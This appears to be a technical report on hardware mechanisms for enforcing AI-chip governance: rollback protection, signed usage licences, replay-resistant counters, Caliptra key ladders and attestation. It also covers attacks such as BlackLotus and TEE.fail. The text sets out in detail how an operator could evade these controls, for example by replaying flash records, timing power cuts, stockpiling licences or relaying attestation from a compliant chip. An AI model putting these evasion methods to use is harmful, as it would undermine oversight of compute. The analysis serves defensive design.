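In February 2021, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, during a shortage that cryptocurrency miners had made worse. To deter miners, it roughly halved the card's Ethereum mining speed. Nvidia said nobody could remove the limit because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another through a secure handshake.

In March Nvidia itself released a test driver, version 470.05, that lifted the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew it, saying it contained code for internal development, but people already had copies. The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, so no attacker had to defeat the handshake.

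Nvidia could not make the cards it had already sold refuse that driver. In May it began shipping revised RTX 3060s that needed a newer driver, but owners of the earlier cards could keep mining with 470.05. One mistaken release undid the restriction for as long as the hardware accepted it. This was not strictly a firmware rollback, because a driver runs on the host computer, but the same logic applies to firmware.

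A version counter would have helped only in part. Nvidia could have published a corrected driver that raised a minimum version stored on the card, after which the card would have refused 470.05. Gamers would have installed the update, but miners would have known to avoid it and kept the driver they had. Petrie describes the same weakness in firmware-based licensing, where a single flawed release remains exploitable indefinitely on any chip that has not since raised its minimum version. He recommends thorough testing before each release, which would make such mistakes rarer.

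### Revoking by list

Personal computers mostly use a list of forbidden software instead of a counter. UEFI, the standard for PC startup firmware, includes a form of secure boot with two lists. One contains the certificates and hashes the computer accepts, and the other, called dbx, contains those it must refuse.

BlackLotus, malware on sale to criminals since at least October 2022, used a rollback attack to exploit a flaw in Windows' boot manager, the program that starts the operating system. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but BlackLotus brought its own copy of the old boot manager. Computers still accepted that copy because Microsoft had signed it and nobody had added it to dbx. The security company ESET confirmed in March 2023 that the attack worked on fully updated Windows 11 computers.

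Microsoft left the old boot managers off the list partly because installation discs, backups and recovery drives around the world contained them and would have stopped working. Limited space was another reason, since many PCs have only about 32 kilobytes for dbx. Each forbidden hash takes 48 bytes, so fewer than 700 fit. After BootHole, a flaw in a widely used Linux boot program, was discovered in 2020, a single round of revocations used about a third of that space.

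One advantage of a list over a counter is that it can ban releases selectively. If release 5 introduced a flaw and release 7 fixed it, a list can ban releases 5 and 6 while older ones stay usable, whereas a counter has to exclude everything before 7. But the list grows with every file it bans. Storing one SHA-256 hash in fuses would take 256 bits, twice as many as Caliptra's whole counter.

Microsoft and the Linux developers have since moved towards counters. From 2021, Linux boot programs began to carry generation numbers, and the computer stores a minimum for each component. Microsoft's response to BlackLotus, which it began to release in May 2023, has four steps. The computer first adds a new 2023 certificate to those it accepts, then installs a boot manager signed under it. Next, it adds the old 2011 certificate to dbx, which bans every boot manager signed under that certificate. Finally,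 it stores an SVN in its firmware, and the new boot manager will not run if its own SVN is lower.

Progress has been slow because a mistake can stop computers from starting. In August 2024 a Windows update that raised the Linux minimums locked some people out of Linux on machines with both systems. They could fix this by temporarily turning secure boot off and deleting the new minimums, which would have been impossible if the minimums had been stored in fuses. Microsoft left the BlackLotus revocations optional at first. It said it would not enforce them before January 2026 and would give at least six months' warning.

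The 2011 certificates began to expire in June 2026, and the one for Windows' boot manager followed in October. Microsoft has been distributing the replacements through Windows Update. PC firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks boot software, so an expired certificate is not revoked. Almost five years after Microsoft repaired the flaw, a PC that trusts the 2011 certificate still accepts the vulnerable boot managers until someone completes the third step.

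All of this protects only owners who want it, because the owner of a PC can usually turn secure boot off or restore the original lists from a setup menu. A list in this form would therefore not constrain an operator.

### An operator who declines the update

Neither a list nor a counter makes anyone install new firmware. Caliptra raises its minimum only after it authenticates a newer release, so an operator who never loads one keeps the old minimum.

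Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough where the verifier only wants truthful reports. The chip's signed statement shows which set of rules it applies to, so the verifier can reject statements based on old rules. Voluntary updates fail when the chip itself has to enforce a new limit, because the operator can decline to install it.

For that case, they propose that each licence specify a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor would stop the AI chip if it had run too long without a new licence, or if the licence required a newer version than the one installed. Suppose licences last three months, and from 1 April the approvers issue only licences that require version 8. An operator who received a licence on 31 March can run version 7 until the end of June. After that, the operator must install version 8 or leave the chip idle.

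The length of a licence is therefore the longest delay before a new rule takes effect, unless the operator has saved up licences. One-week licences would be better than three-month ones in an emergency, but a data centre without an internet connection would have to bring in new licences every week. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, so that licences could enter without letting the operator's secrets out.

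The chip also has to measure time. If it counts its own working cycles instead of using a secure clock, an operator can leave some chips switched off and save their licensed cycles for later. A three-month licence might then still allow a chip to run old firmware a year later. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a possible remedy.

Licences cannot replace the fuse counter, because firmware released before licensing was introduced does not check for them. The counter must first be raised far enough to block all such firmware. On new chips, the factory can do this before delivery, as Petrie recommends. On chips already in use, the operator has to cooperate once, and the verifier needs proof that the counter was raised.

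A flaw in the licence check would be the worst case. If version 7 has a bug that lets it run without a licence, the operator can stay on version 7 for ever. The approvers can sign a repaired version 8 with a higher SVN, but they cannot make the chip load it. They can force a reluctant operator to update only while the licence check in the installed version works, so this small piece of code deserves as much scrutiny as the boot ROM.

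### Updates that nobody can reverse

Rollback protection could also lock in an abusive update. Suppose three of five approvers sign a version 9 that halves the speed of chips in a rival's data centres, and give it a higher SVN. Once those chips have raised their minimum SVN, their operators cannot go back to version 8. The operators could have refused to install version 9, but their licences would then have run out.

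The approvers can still undo the change by giving the code of version 8 an SVN at least as high as the new minimum and signing it again. CHIPS Alliance describes a similar remedy, a new release with a high enough SVN, for a manufacturer that raises the minimum by mistake. The fuses therefore restrict operators much more than signers, and a remedy that the majority controls would do little to reassure a state that distrusts the majority.

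Signers could do permanent damage by using up the counter. In Caliptra, a single release with an SVN of 128 could do this. Every later release would also need an SVN of 128, so the chip could never use the SVN to refuse an outdated one. The Open Compute Project's example version check limits this risk by letting each update raise the stored number by only one step. Caliptra has a separate fuse setting for the highest SVN it will accept in a manifest, which could serve the same purpose for manifests.

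It would be safer to blow fuses only for security flaws and to use licences for ordinary policy changes. If version 9 had kept the old SVN and only the licences had required chips to run it, the next licences could allow version 8 again. The approvers would still have to agree, but no chip would have changed permanently.

Some operators will want protection that does not depend on the approvers. One option is a basic set of permitted uses that no update can remove. In the version that Petrie and Aarne discuss, the chip would always run under this baseline, though at reduced performance. An operator who found version 9 intolerable could use the baseline instead and keep part of the hardware's value.

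Choosing how much performance to guarantee is difficult. At half speed, an operator with 100,000 chips would keep the equivalent of 50,000, which might be enough for the training run that an agreement was meant to prevent. At one hundredth of full speed, it would keep the equivalent of 1,000, and the guarantee would be worth little to a company that had paid for all 100,000. The right level also changes as better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power, but the chip's baseline cannot change.

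A baseline is also a permanent exception to rollback protection. The chip must accept it however old it gets, because approvers could otherwise remove it by raising the minimum version above it. If someone finds a way to lift the speed limit in the baseline code, every chip with that code can run at full speed without a licence, and the approvers cannot force a fix.

Designers could lower this risk by keeping the baseline very simple, for example by using a fixed circuit rather than a program to slow the chip down. They could also allow repairs that both the approvers and the operator sign. Honest operators would probably agree to a genuine repair, but an operator who planned to exploit the flaw would refuse.

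## Protecting licences, usage records and secrets from replay

Rollback protection keeps old firmware off a chip, but current firmware can still act on old data. Suppose a chip records the number of the last licence it used, 41, in ordinary flash memory. The operator copies the flash, uses licence 42, and then writes the copy back. At the next start, the chip runs genuine, up-to-date firmware, reads 41 from the flash, and accepts licence 42 again. This is a replay attack, and the operator could repeat it for as long as the chip works.

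Signing the note does not prevent this. A signature stops the operator from changing 42 to 41, but the copied note was genuinely signed when 41 was correct. Encryption fails for the same reason. The chip needs at least a little memory that the operator cannot return to an earlier state.

Replay also threatens usage records. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the manufacturer or a regulator could renew licences only after auditors receive evidence that the chips' recent use followed the rules. Auditors could not rely on this evidence if an operator could use replay to wipe a month of training from the record.

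### How an offline licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a licence as a small signed file.

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Allowance | How many clock cycles the chip may run (10¹⁵ in Petrie's example) |
| Device ID | Which chip the licence is for |
| Licence ID | A serial number that rises with each new licence |
| Signature | Proof that the regulator issued the licence |

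The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so an operator cannot replace the key without breaking the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. After secure boot, the chip does the following:

```
meter = 0
repeat:
    look for a stored licence where
        the signature verifies with the regulator's key
        and device_ID = this chip's ID
        and licence_ID > last_used_ID
        and the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example)
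    if there is none:
        report an error and wait for a new licence
    last_used_ID = licence_ID          # saved in secure memory
    meter = meter + allowance
    run normally, subtracting clock cycles, until meter = 0
    halt
```

The chip records the licence as used before it adds the allowance. If the operator cuts the power between these steps, they lose the licence. If the chip added the allowance first, cutting the power might let them use the licence twice.

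Petrie chose clock cycles because they closely track how long a chip is in use and every AI chip can count them. A chip probably has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering. Clock cycles are a crude measure, since they don't distinguish a weather simulation from the training of a frontier model. But Petrie only wants to switch chips on or off, and he expects this to be simpler than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognise one kind of work. O'Gara and colleagues list finer measures, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers and energy. Metering several at once would make tampering harder.

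The device ID stops an operator from using one licence on thousands of chips, if the operator cannot change the ID. If a chip has secure memory but no ID, its firmware can generate a random ID and store it in that memory.

An operator might also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Ten unused licences of 18 days each would keep a chip running for six months. Petrie proposes that, before issuing more licences, the regulator demand an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock, which would let each licence carry an expiry date. The clock would have to keep running while the chip is off, and resist attempts to slow it by changing the temperature or interfering with its power supply.

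An operator with access to the chip's wiring might also stop the meter from counting properly, so Petrie would have the chip discard its remaining allowance if the meter's readings disagree. Or the operator might find a way to run work without triggering the check for whether the meter has reached zero. Petrie would tie that check to an operation that the chip has to perform constantly. He offers no general way to protect the circuit that halts the chip, because the right protection depends on the chip's design.

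### The fuse budget

Petrie thinks it would be much safer to record used licences in spare eFuse bits than in flash. A chip could blow one fuse for each licence, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits may be free.

At 1.7 GHz, roughly the speed of a current data-centre GPU, a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

With 100 spare fuses, the chip could therefore run for 681 days, or less than two years. For a chip with *N* spare fuses to last for a time *T*, each licence must cover at least *T*/*N*. The table applies this to a service life of five years.

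| Spare fuses | Running time on 10¹⁵-cycle licences | Licence needed for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 170 days | 73 days, or 10.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles |
| 50 | 340 days | 37 days, or 5.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 18 days, or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles |
| 269 | 5 years | 6.8 days, or 10¹⁵ cycles |

These figures assume that the chip never restarts. In Petrie's basic design, the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so every start uses a new licence and another fuse. A chip with 100 fuses that restarts once a month would use two fuses a month with 18-day licences, or 120 in five years, and so would run out. With 31-day licences it would use one a month, leaving 40 for unplanned restarts. A chip that restarts every week needs 261 fuses over five years, however long its licences are.

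Longer licences also make the regulator slower to respond in an emergency.

A design that saves fuses by blowing one for every ten licences, and counts the nine in between in flash, is vulnerable to replay. The operator could restore an earlier copy of the flash after the ninth licence and never reach the tenth.

The rule that a new licence needs a higher ID than the last also has to change if fuses hold the count. Recording a licence with the ID 100 would blow all 100 fuses at once, and the chip could never record another. Accepting only the next number in the sequence would be safer. If a licence file went missing, the regulator could issue another with the same number, because the chip would accept only one of them.

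### Asking the regulator at every start

Petrie proposes that a chip with no secure memory to spare request permission each time it starts. The chip generates a request that contains a random number, and the operator sends it to the regulator. The regulator signs the request and returns it, and the chip runs for a set number of operations before it needs a new approval. An old approval won't work because it contains a different random number.

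This uses no fuses, and it prevents stockpiling because nobody can approve a request before it exists. But it depends on a good source of random numbers. If an operator could make the chip produce the same number twice, the old approval would work again.

The main drawback is that the regulator has to be available whenever a chip starts. After a power cut, a data centre with 100,000 chips would send 100,000 requests. A regulator that could sign 1,000 a second would clear them in under two minutes, but if its service were down, none of the chips could start until it came back. An attacker could therefore keep the chips idle by taking down the regulator's servers instead of attacking the data centre.

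Isolated data centres can receive ordinary licences through a one-way data diode, but requests also have to leave the building. The requests are short, but an operator who distrusts the chip's designer may worry about the random number in them, because the chip could be designed to put encrypted secrets there instead, and nobody could distinguish those from a real random number.

### How a small counter protects a large record

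Fuses can count licences, but they are too few to hold a detailed record of use. The chip can keep that record in ordinary flash if it also has a small counter that the operator cannot turn back.

The chip needs a secret key *K*, which it uses to compute a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that nobody can produce without the key. When it saves its data for the *n*th time, it calculates

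*t* = MAC(*K*, *n* ‖ data)

The chip writes the number *n*, the data and the tag *t* to flash, and raises the trusted counter to *n*. When it next loads the record, it checks that the tag is valid and that the record's number equals the counter. If the operator restores an earlier copy, the tag is still valid but the number is too low, so the chip rejects the copy.

A terabyte of usage logs needs no more trusted memory than a single licence, because the tag can cover a hash of the whole log. The operator can still erase the flash, in which case the chip must stop and request help. If it restarted from zero as if it were new, the operator could erase the record to get the same result as replaying an old one.

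This arrangement would also let a chip keep its unused allowance when it powers off, which Petrie's basic design cannot do.

### Where to keep the counter

The safest place for this data is inside the chip, but many AI chips have no rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power. Phones and some computers use a replay-protected memory block (RPMB), a small area of a flash storage chip with its own counter. The processor and the storage chip share a 256-bit key, which the manufacturer programs once. To write, the processor sends the data, the current counter value and a message authentication code (MAC) computed with the key. The storage chip checks the counter value and the MAC, saves the data and adds one to the counter, so it rejects a copy of the same command sent later. To read, the processor sends a random number, which the storage chip includes in its authenticated reply, so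 the processor can detect an old reply.

The counter has 32 bits, enough for one write a second for 136 years. The weak point for governance is the storage chip, a separate component that the operator can reach and could replace with a blank one. The processor must therefore block the setup of a new key after it leaves the factory.

A trusted platform module (TPM), the security chip in many PCs and servers, offers counters as well. An older version of the TPM standard required a counter to withstand an increase every five seconds for seven years, or about 44 million increases in total. In the current version, an owner can delete a counter, but its replacement starts above the highest value that any earlier counter reached. An operator could therefore lose a record by deleting its counter, but could not restore an earlier record that way.

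Several machines can also keep a counter for one another. ROTE, which researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere published in 2017, does this for programs running in protected areas of Intel processors. Before a program relies on new data, it sends the new counter value to a group of machines and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, it retrieves the latest value from the group.

The number of machines that must answer depends on how many might give false answers. If *q* out of *n* machines must answer each time, any two sets of *q* machines share at least 2*q* − *n* members. If this overlap is larger than the number of machines that might give false answers, it includes at least one machine that holds the latest value and reports it correctly. With five machines, one of which might give false answers, three answers are too few because the overlap could be that machine alone.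 Four answers give an overlap of at least three.

Nimble, which researchers at Microsoft and several universities presented in 2023, applies a similar idea to cloud services. The data stays in ordinary cloud storage, and a group of small trusted programs stores only a hash of the latest state.

Both systems can protect a customer from a server that someone else controls, but they protect less against an operator who owns every machine in the group. The ROTE paper shows that an attacker must reset all participating machines to defeat the system. This is hard for an intruder, but the owner of the building can do it by switching off the power. To prevent this, some of the machines would have to belong to the verifier or to other parties, and the chip would again depend on an outside connection.

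### Wear, speed and sudden power cuts

A meter that counts clock cycles changes more than a billion times a second, far faster than any permanent memory can record. Flash memory also wears out, and a block may last for about 1,000 to 100,000 rewrites, depending on its type. At one save a second, even the most durable block would last only about 28 hours, though a chip can spread the writes over many blocks. Saving once an hour for five years takes about 44,000 writes.

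Counters built into processors have had the same problem. The ROTE paper measured Intel's counters and found that each increase took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory failed after about a million writes. A program that increased the counter continuously would have worn out the memory within about three days.

O'Gara and colleagues propose keeping the running total in fast memory and copying it to flash every hour or so, with a capacitor to power one last save if the power fails. This handles accidental power cuts, but an operator might remove or drain the capacitor, so it would need to be inside a tamper-protected enclosure. They also mention rounding the count up at each start, which needs no capacitor. If the chip adds a full hour whenever it starts, the operator gains nothing by cutting the power just before an hourly save.

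Each save involves two writes, one for the record and one for the counter, and the power can fail between them. If the chip raises the counter first, a power failure can leave it with a record whose number is too low, and it will reject its own data. The chip should write the new record to a spare slot, raise the counter, and only then erase the old record. No matter when the power fails, one of the records will match the counter.

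In 2020 Western Digital disclosed a related weakness in replay-protected memory blocks. An attacker who controlled the connection could make a successful write appear to the processor to have failed. Firmware should therefore read the memory again before proceeding.

An operator can also cut the power deliberately to hide usage. Suppose the counter is at 7, and the chip writes record 8, which lists 10 hours of use. The operator copies this record and cuts the power before the counter changes. The chip restarts from record 7, runs for longer, and writes a different record 8 that lists 30 hours. Once the counter reaches 8, the operator replaces this record with the earlier copy. The copy's tag and number are correct, so the chip accepts it, and 20 hours of use disappear from the record.

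The chip can prevent this by recording each hour of work as used, then raising the counter, and only then starting the work. Two records with the same counter value will then always show the same amount of use. If the power is cut, the operator loses at most an hour, whereas in Petrie's basic design they lose whatever remains of an 18-day licence. If the record also contains details that can vary, such as which programs ran, the chip needs to keep a hash of the latest record in trusted memory as well as the counter.

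### Secrets that old firmware cannot read

A chip also has to protect secrets, such as the key that authenticates its usage records. If every firmware version can calculate the same key, an operator can start an old version with a known flaw and use the flaw to extract the key. Version checks block this only after the chip's minimum allowed version has risen above the flawed one, and CHIPS Alliance deliberately allows the minimum to lag behind the running version.

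Caliptra therefore offers keys that depend on the firmware's SVN. CHIPS Alliance calls the arrangement a key ladder. The boot ROM begins with a secret that is unique to the chip and derives a key for the highest possible version. It then applies a one-way function *F* repeatedly to get the keys for lower versions:

*K*ₛ = *F*(*K*ₛ₊₁)

If the highest SVN is 128 and the firmware's SVN is 6, the ROM applies *F* 122 times and gives the firmware only the result, *K*₆. The firmware can apply *F* once more to get *K*₅ and read data from the previous version. It cannot calculate *K*₇, because that would require reversing *F*. After an update, the new firmware can read the old data and re-encrypt it under its own key.

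The ladder also depends on the chip's life-cycle state and on whether the debug port is locked. A chip with an open debug port gets different keys, so someone using the port cannot read secrets from normal operation.

Caliptra can update its firmware without losing power, and the ROM tracks the lowest SVN that has run since the last cold start. If a chip starts with SVN 5 and updates to SVN 6, the new firmware still receives only *K*₅ until the next cold start, when it gets *K*₆. This prevents flawed firmware with SVN 5 from obtaining the newer key by staying active through the update. But a data centre that avoids restarts will delay the change of keys, and under Petrie's basic design each restart uses up a licence.

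The ladder does not prevent replay. If an operator restores an old file that version 6 encrypted, version 6 can still read it, so the chip needs a counter as well. The ladder also cannot protect copies made before an update. If someone has a copy of a secret encrypted under *K*₅ and uses a flaw in version 5 to extract that key, encrypting the secret again under *K*₆ does not help, and the chip has to replace the secret itself.

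### Keeping secrets through a restart

Caliptra can also tie a secret to everything that has run since the chip started. Its firmware does this indirectly, according to CHIPS Alliance. An outside device such as a TPM can lock up, or "seal", the secret and release it only if Caliptra lets the processor use a particular key. That key depends on the measurements of the processor's other firmware and on the order in which updates arrived.

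This can leave a chip unable to access its own secrets. Suppose a processor starts with microcode A, then updates to B and C without restarting. Its key depends on the sequence A, B, C. The processor has also saved C to permanent storage, so the next time it starts directly with C. That shorter sequence produces a different key, so the TPM keeps the secret locked.

To avoid this, the processor can request from Caliptra, before a restart, the public key that would result if only C had run, and seal the secret again for that key. If Caliptra's own firmware is due to change too, the new version has to be installed first, because one version cannot compute another's keys in advance. An unexpected power cut leaves no time for this. The processor might then recover the secret by repeating the whole sequence of updates, but not if it can no longer start with A.

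OpenTitan takes a simpler approach for its ROM extension. *Identities and Root Keys* explains that the chip keeps the same manufacturer identity when it installs a validated update, so the keys that seal its secrets survive. Nobody has to prepare for a restart, and a sudden power cut does no harm. However, an older extension with a valid signature may be able to reach the same secrets for as long as the chip accepts it, so raising the minimum version after a security fix is more urgent.

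## Attestation: proving which firmware runs and where the version counter stands

A remote verifier learns what firmware a chip is running from the chip's signed attestations. Suppose version 7 has a flaw in its usage limit and version 8 fixes it. The verifier sends a challenge, and the chip proves that it is running version 8. If the minimum version stored on the chip is still 7, the operator can then restart the chip with version 7 and return to version 8 before the next challenge.

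The verifier needs proof of both the running firmware and the minimum version allowed. Proof of the running firmware goes out of date at the next restart. Proof that the minimum has reached 8 lasts as long as the chip does if fuses hold the count, but the operator might be running a later release that the verifier has never examined.

Each challenge contains a fresh random number, which the chip signs along with its report so that the operator cannot reuse an old report. The verifier also needs reason to believe that the signing key is inside a genuine chip and that only the firmware named in the report can use it.

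### Keys that depend on the firmware

Caliptra meets both needs with DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. A DICE chip calculates its signing keys at every cold start instead of storing them. It derives them from a device secret and the hashes of the code it is about to run, so different code gets different keys.

In simplified form, Caliptra calculates four values:

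*s*₁ = *F*(device secret)

*s*₂ = *F*(*s*₁, field entropy)

*s*₃ = *F*(*s*₂, settings and hash of the first-stage code)

*s*₄ = *F*(*s*₃, hash of the main firmware)

*F* is a one-way function, so nobody can compute *s*₃ from *s*₄. The device secret comes from a 512-bit seed that the factory programs into fuses in scrambled form. Only the hardware can unscramble the seed, and firmware never has access to the result. Field entropy is random data that the owner can add after delivery. Each of the four values produces two key pairs, one for elliptic-curve signatures and one for ML-DSA.

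The chip uses each key to sign a certificate for the next. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to its holder and can include other facts, such as a firmware hash. The whole chain looks like this:

| Key | Who signs its certificate | What the certificate adds |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID (manufacturer identity) | The manufacturer, in the factory | The manufacturer certified this chip |
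| LDevID (owner identity) | The boot ROM, with the IDevID key | The same chip holds this second key, which also depends on the field entropy |
| AliasFMC | The boot ROM, with the LDevID key | Settings, version numbers and the first-stage code |
| AliasRT | The first-stage code, with the AliasFMC key | The main firmware |
| Leaf key | The main firmware, with the AliasRT key | The update history and measurements of the processor's other firmware |

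A verifier starts with the manufacturer's public key and checks each signature in the chain in turn. The leaf key at the end signs the random number from the challenge.

According to the CHIPS Alliance ROM specification, the ROM erases the IDevID and LDevID private keys as soon as it has used them, before any updatable code runs. The first-stage code likewise keeps *s*₃ from the main firmware. An attacker who takes over the main firmware can therefore get only that firmware's own key. If they manage to start a modified version, the first-stage code signs a certificate containing that version's hash. The malicious firmware can sign any statement, but the verifier can tell from the hash in the attached certificate that the code is not approved.

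### Where the version counter appears

The AliasFMC certificate contains most of what a verifier needs to know about rollback.

| Item | How it appears | What the verifier wants to see |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse SVN, the stored minimum | A number | At least the SVN of the oldest acceptable release |
| Firmware SVN | A number | The SVN of an approved release |
| Debug state | A flag, and part of a hash | Debug port locked |
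| Fuse that turns off version checks | Part of a hash | Blank |
| Hash of the owner's key | Part of a hash | The owner that the verifier expects |
| Whether fuses fix the owner's key | Part of a hash | Depends on who is supposed to approve firmware |

The chip in the opening example has a fuse SVN of 7 and a firmware SVN of 8. Its firmware is up to date but can still be rolled back to a version with an SVN of 7.

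Checking only the chip's minimum version and the firmware's SVN can lead a verifier to the wrong conclusion. If the fuse that turns off version checks has blown, a chip may have a minimum of 8, run firmware with an SVN of 8, and still accept version 7 at the next start. That fuse appears only inside a 384-bit hash, along with the life-cycle state, the manufacturer's key and several other settings. Because the verifier can't extract individual settings from the hash, it calculates the hash that a correctly configured chip would produce and compares the two. A mismatch shows that some setting is wrong but not which one, although the operator could supply the individual values for the verifier to hash.

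The ROM also records the minimum as 0 in its boot measurements if version checks are off. Those measurements are used to calculate *s*₃, so blowing the fuse changes the AliasFMC key as well.

The ROM creates this certificate during a cold start, so if the chip raises its minimum SVN during that same start, the new number may not appear in the certificate until the next cold start. The fuse SVN in the certificate covers only Caliptra's own firmware, so a usage limit in another component needs separate evidence.

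### Looking for a bad version in the past

Caliptra can replace its main firmware without restarting, so firmware that a chip ran earlier can still affect it. In an example from CHIPS Alliance, a chip runs version C, and an earlier version, B, is bad. The chip may have updated directly from A to C, or it may have run B in between, and B could have tampered with data that C still uses. The hash of the running firmware is the same in both cases.

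Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative measurement of its main firmware, as it does for its first-stage code. The first-stage code adds each version's hash before launching that version. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three hashes, the two histories produce

A → C: H(H(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *c*)

A → B → C: H(H(H(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*) ‖ *c*)

The real calculation includes a little more data but works the same way. The operator sends the verifier a log of the updates along with the chip's signed evidence. Nobody has to protect this log. If the operator deletes B from it, the verifier calculates the first value from the log, finds the second value in the chip's certificate, and knows that the log is false.

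The verifier has to check the evidence in the right order:

1. It confirms the chip's identity through the manufacturer's or owner's signature.
2. It compares the settings and first-stage code in the AliasFMC certificate with values it knows to be good.
3. It checks the AliasRT certificate to see which main firmware is running. If this is B, the verifier stops, because B could misreport everything that follows.
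4. If A or C is running, it accepts the cumulative measurement, recalculates that measurement from the log, and looks for B.
5. It checks that the leaf key has signed the random number it just sent.

B cannot remove its own entry from the cumulative measurement. But Caliptra stores its measurements of the processor's other firmware in ordinary working memory, and B could have altered those. If the log contains B, the verifier should disregard those measurements until the chip's next cold start.

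Caliptra also tracks the history of other components and counts their restarts. Suppose a component starts with firmware A, restarts once, updates to B and then restarts twice. Its log needs only two lines, A at count 0 and B at count 2. If the counter is at 4, the verifier can reconstruct the sequence A, A, B, B, B and check it against the measurement.

All of this evidence covers only the time since the last cold start, because a loss of power clears the registers. An operator could run B for a month, cut the power, start the chip with C and present a clean record. The keys would not reveal the restart, since the same secret and firmware always produce the same keys.

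The fuse SVN covers part of this gap, because the chip cannot start B again once the minimum is higher than B's SVN. Caliptra's certificates offer no evidence about the period before the minimum went up. Frequent challenges at unpredictable times would help, because between two challenges the operator would have to switch to B, do the forbidden work and switch back. A verifier who wants a complete history needs a record that survives power cuts, such as a usage log tied to a counter that the operator can't turn back.

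### What a valid report leaves open

Everything in the chain depends on the first signature, which certifies the chip's IDevID key. The manufacturer produces it with a certificate authority, a signing machine connected to the production line. If this machine signs a key that exists only in a computer program, the program can imitate a Caliptra chip with any firmware and any fuse SVN. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone in the supply chain could submit a false key for certification. Newer versions of Caliptra protect the chip's certification request against alteration, but the specification leaves factory security to the manufacturer. A rival state would also worry that the manufacturer's own government could order false certificates.

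The verifier can reduce this dependence by endorsing chips itself. Caliptra lets an outside authority sign a certificate for the IDevID, LDevID or AliasFMC key, so inspectors could register each chip in person at delivery. They would still have to confirm that each chip was genuine, but a certificate forged later would not be on their list.

Anyone who copies a chip's device secret can do the same damage for that one chip. Field entropy is meant to limit the harm from theft before delivery. The owner programs it in a secure place, restarts the chip and registers the new LDevID. A thief who copied the device secret earlier doesn't know the field entropy, so they cannot calculate the new key. From then on, the owner should reject any other LDevID for that chip, even one with a valid IDevID signature, because the thief could have created it. CHIPS Alliance recommends keeping a list of accepted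 LDevID certificates, since Caliptra has no general service for revoking them.

This procedure assumes that the owner is honest. An operator who had bought a stolen device secret and also chose the field entropy could forge the chip's reports. The verifier's inspectors should therefore supply the field entropy themselves. Even then, the operator keeps the chip and can try to extract both secrets from it.

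Attestation covers only chips that respond to the verifier's request. An operator with 10,000 chips could declare 9,000 and provide an accurate report for each. To detect the other 1,000, the verifier needs sales or production records from the manufacturer, and a way to account for chips that have failed or that the operator has scrapped.

A declared chip might also answer on behalf of another machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding attestation evidence to an encrypted connection between a customer and a cloud server. None stopped an attacker from showing the customer evidence from a genuine server while diverting the data to a malicious one. An operator could similarly let a compliant chip answer every challenge while running the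 restricted work elsewhere. To prevent this, the verifier would have to tie the evidence to the work itself, for example by having the same chip certify the training run.

An attestation report can be accurate even when the firmware is unsafe. The chip hashes the code before running it, so the hash stays the same if an operator later exploits a bug and takes control. A chip running a flawed release with a valid signature produces certificates that the verifier accepts until the verifier removes that release's hash from its approved list.

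### Attacks on attestation in servers

Cloud companies already sell a service, confidential computing, that depends on remote attestation. The server's processor encrypts a customer's virtual machine in memory so that the cloud company cannot read it, and signs a report of what the machine started with. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The customer is in much the same position as a verifier, since someone else owns the hardware and controls most of its software.

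In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed an attack on these systems. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes their device, which was built for under $1,000 and sits between a server's processor and its memory, recording the encrypted traffic. Because the encryption was deterministic, the same data at the same memory address always produced the same ciphertext. The researchers used these patterns to recover an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server, and could then sign reports for software that had no protection. A few weeks earlier, The Hacker News (2025) had reported on Battering RAM, another memory device that could compromise attestation on servers with an older kind of memory.

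The attack also affected Nvidia, although it did not require a key from an Nvidia chip. Usually, a confidential virtual machine on the processor controls the GPU over an encrypted link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a customer checks two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and combined it with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The combination passed Nvidia's attestation while the AI work ran unprotected. A verifier relying on these reports would have confirmed that a compliant GPU existed somewhere, but not that it was doing the work.

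The chipmakers did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its technology's protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Nvidia learned of the findings in June 2025 and acknowledged them, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

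This position is defensible for a cloud company with guards and locked doors, whose customers mainly fear malicious software. It doesn't help a verifier, because the operator owns the building. The weakness also exists because Intel deliberately traded stronger memory encryption for capacity. Its earlier design for personal computers had the stronger encryption but protected only 512 megabytes, while the server design protects up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update, and that some services have instead begun to accept only processors in locations they consider secure. For a treaty, that would mean going back to inspectors and guards.

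Researchers have since found further attacks, some of which need no physical access. One of them concerns version counters. On AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first with SEV-SNP, the key that signs reports depends on the firmware's SVN. AMD derives this key from a root secret by repeated hashing, much as Caliptra's key ladder derives keys for stored data. Old firmware should therefore be unable to calculate a newer version's key, so a signature made with the newest key should prove that the newest firmware is running.

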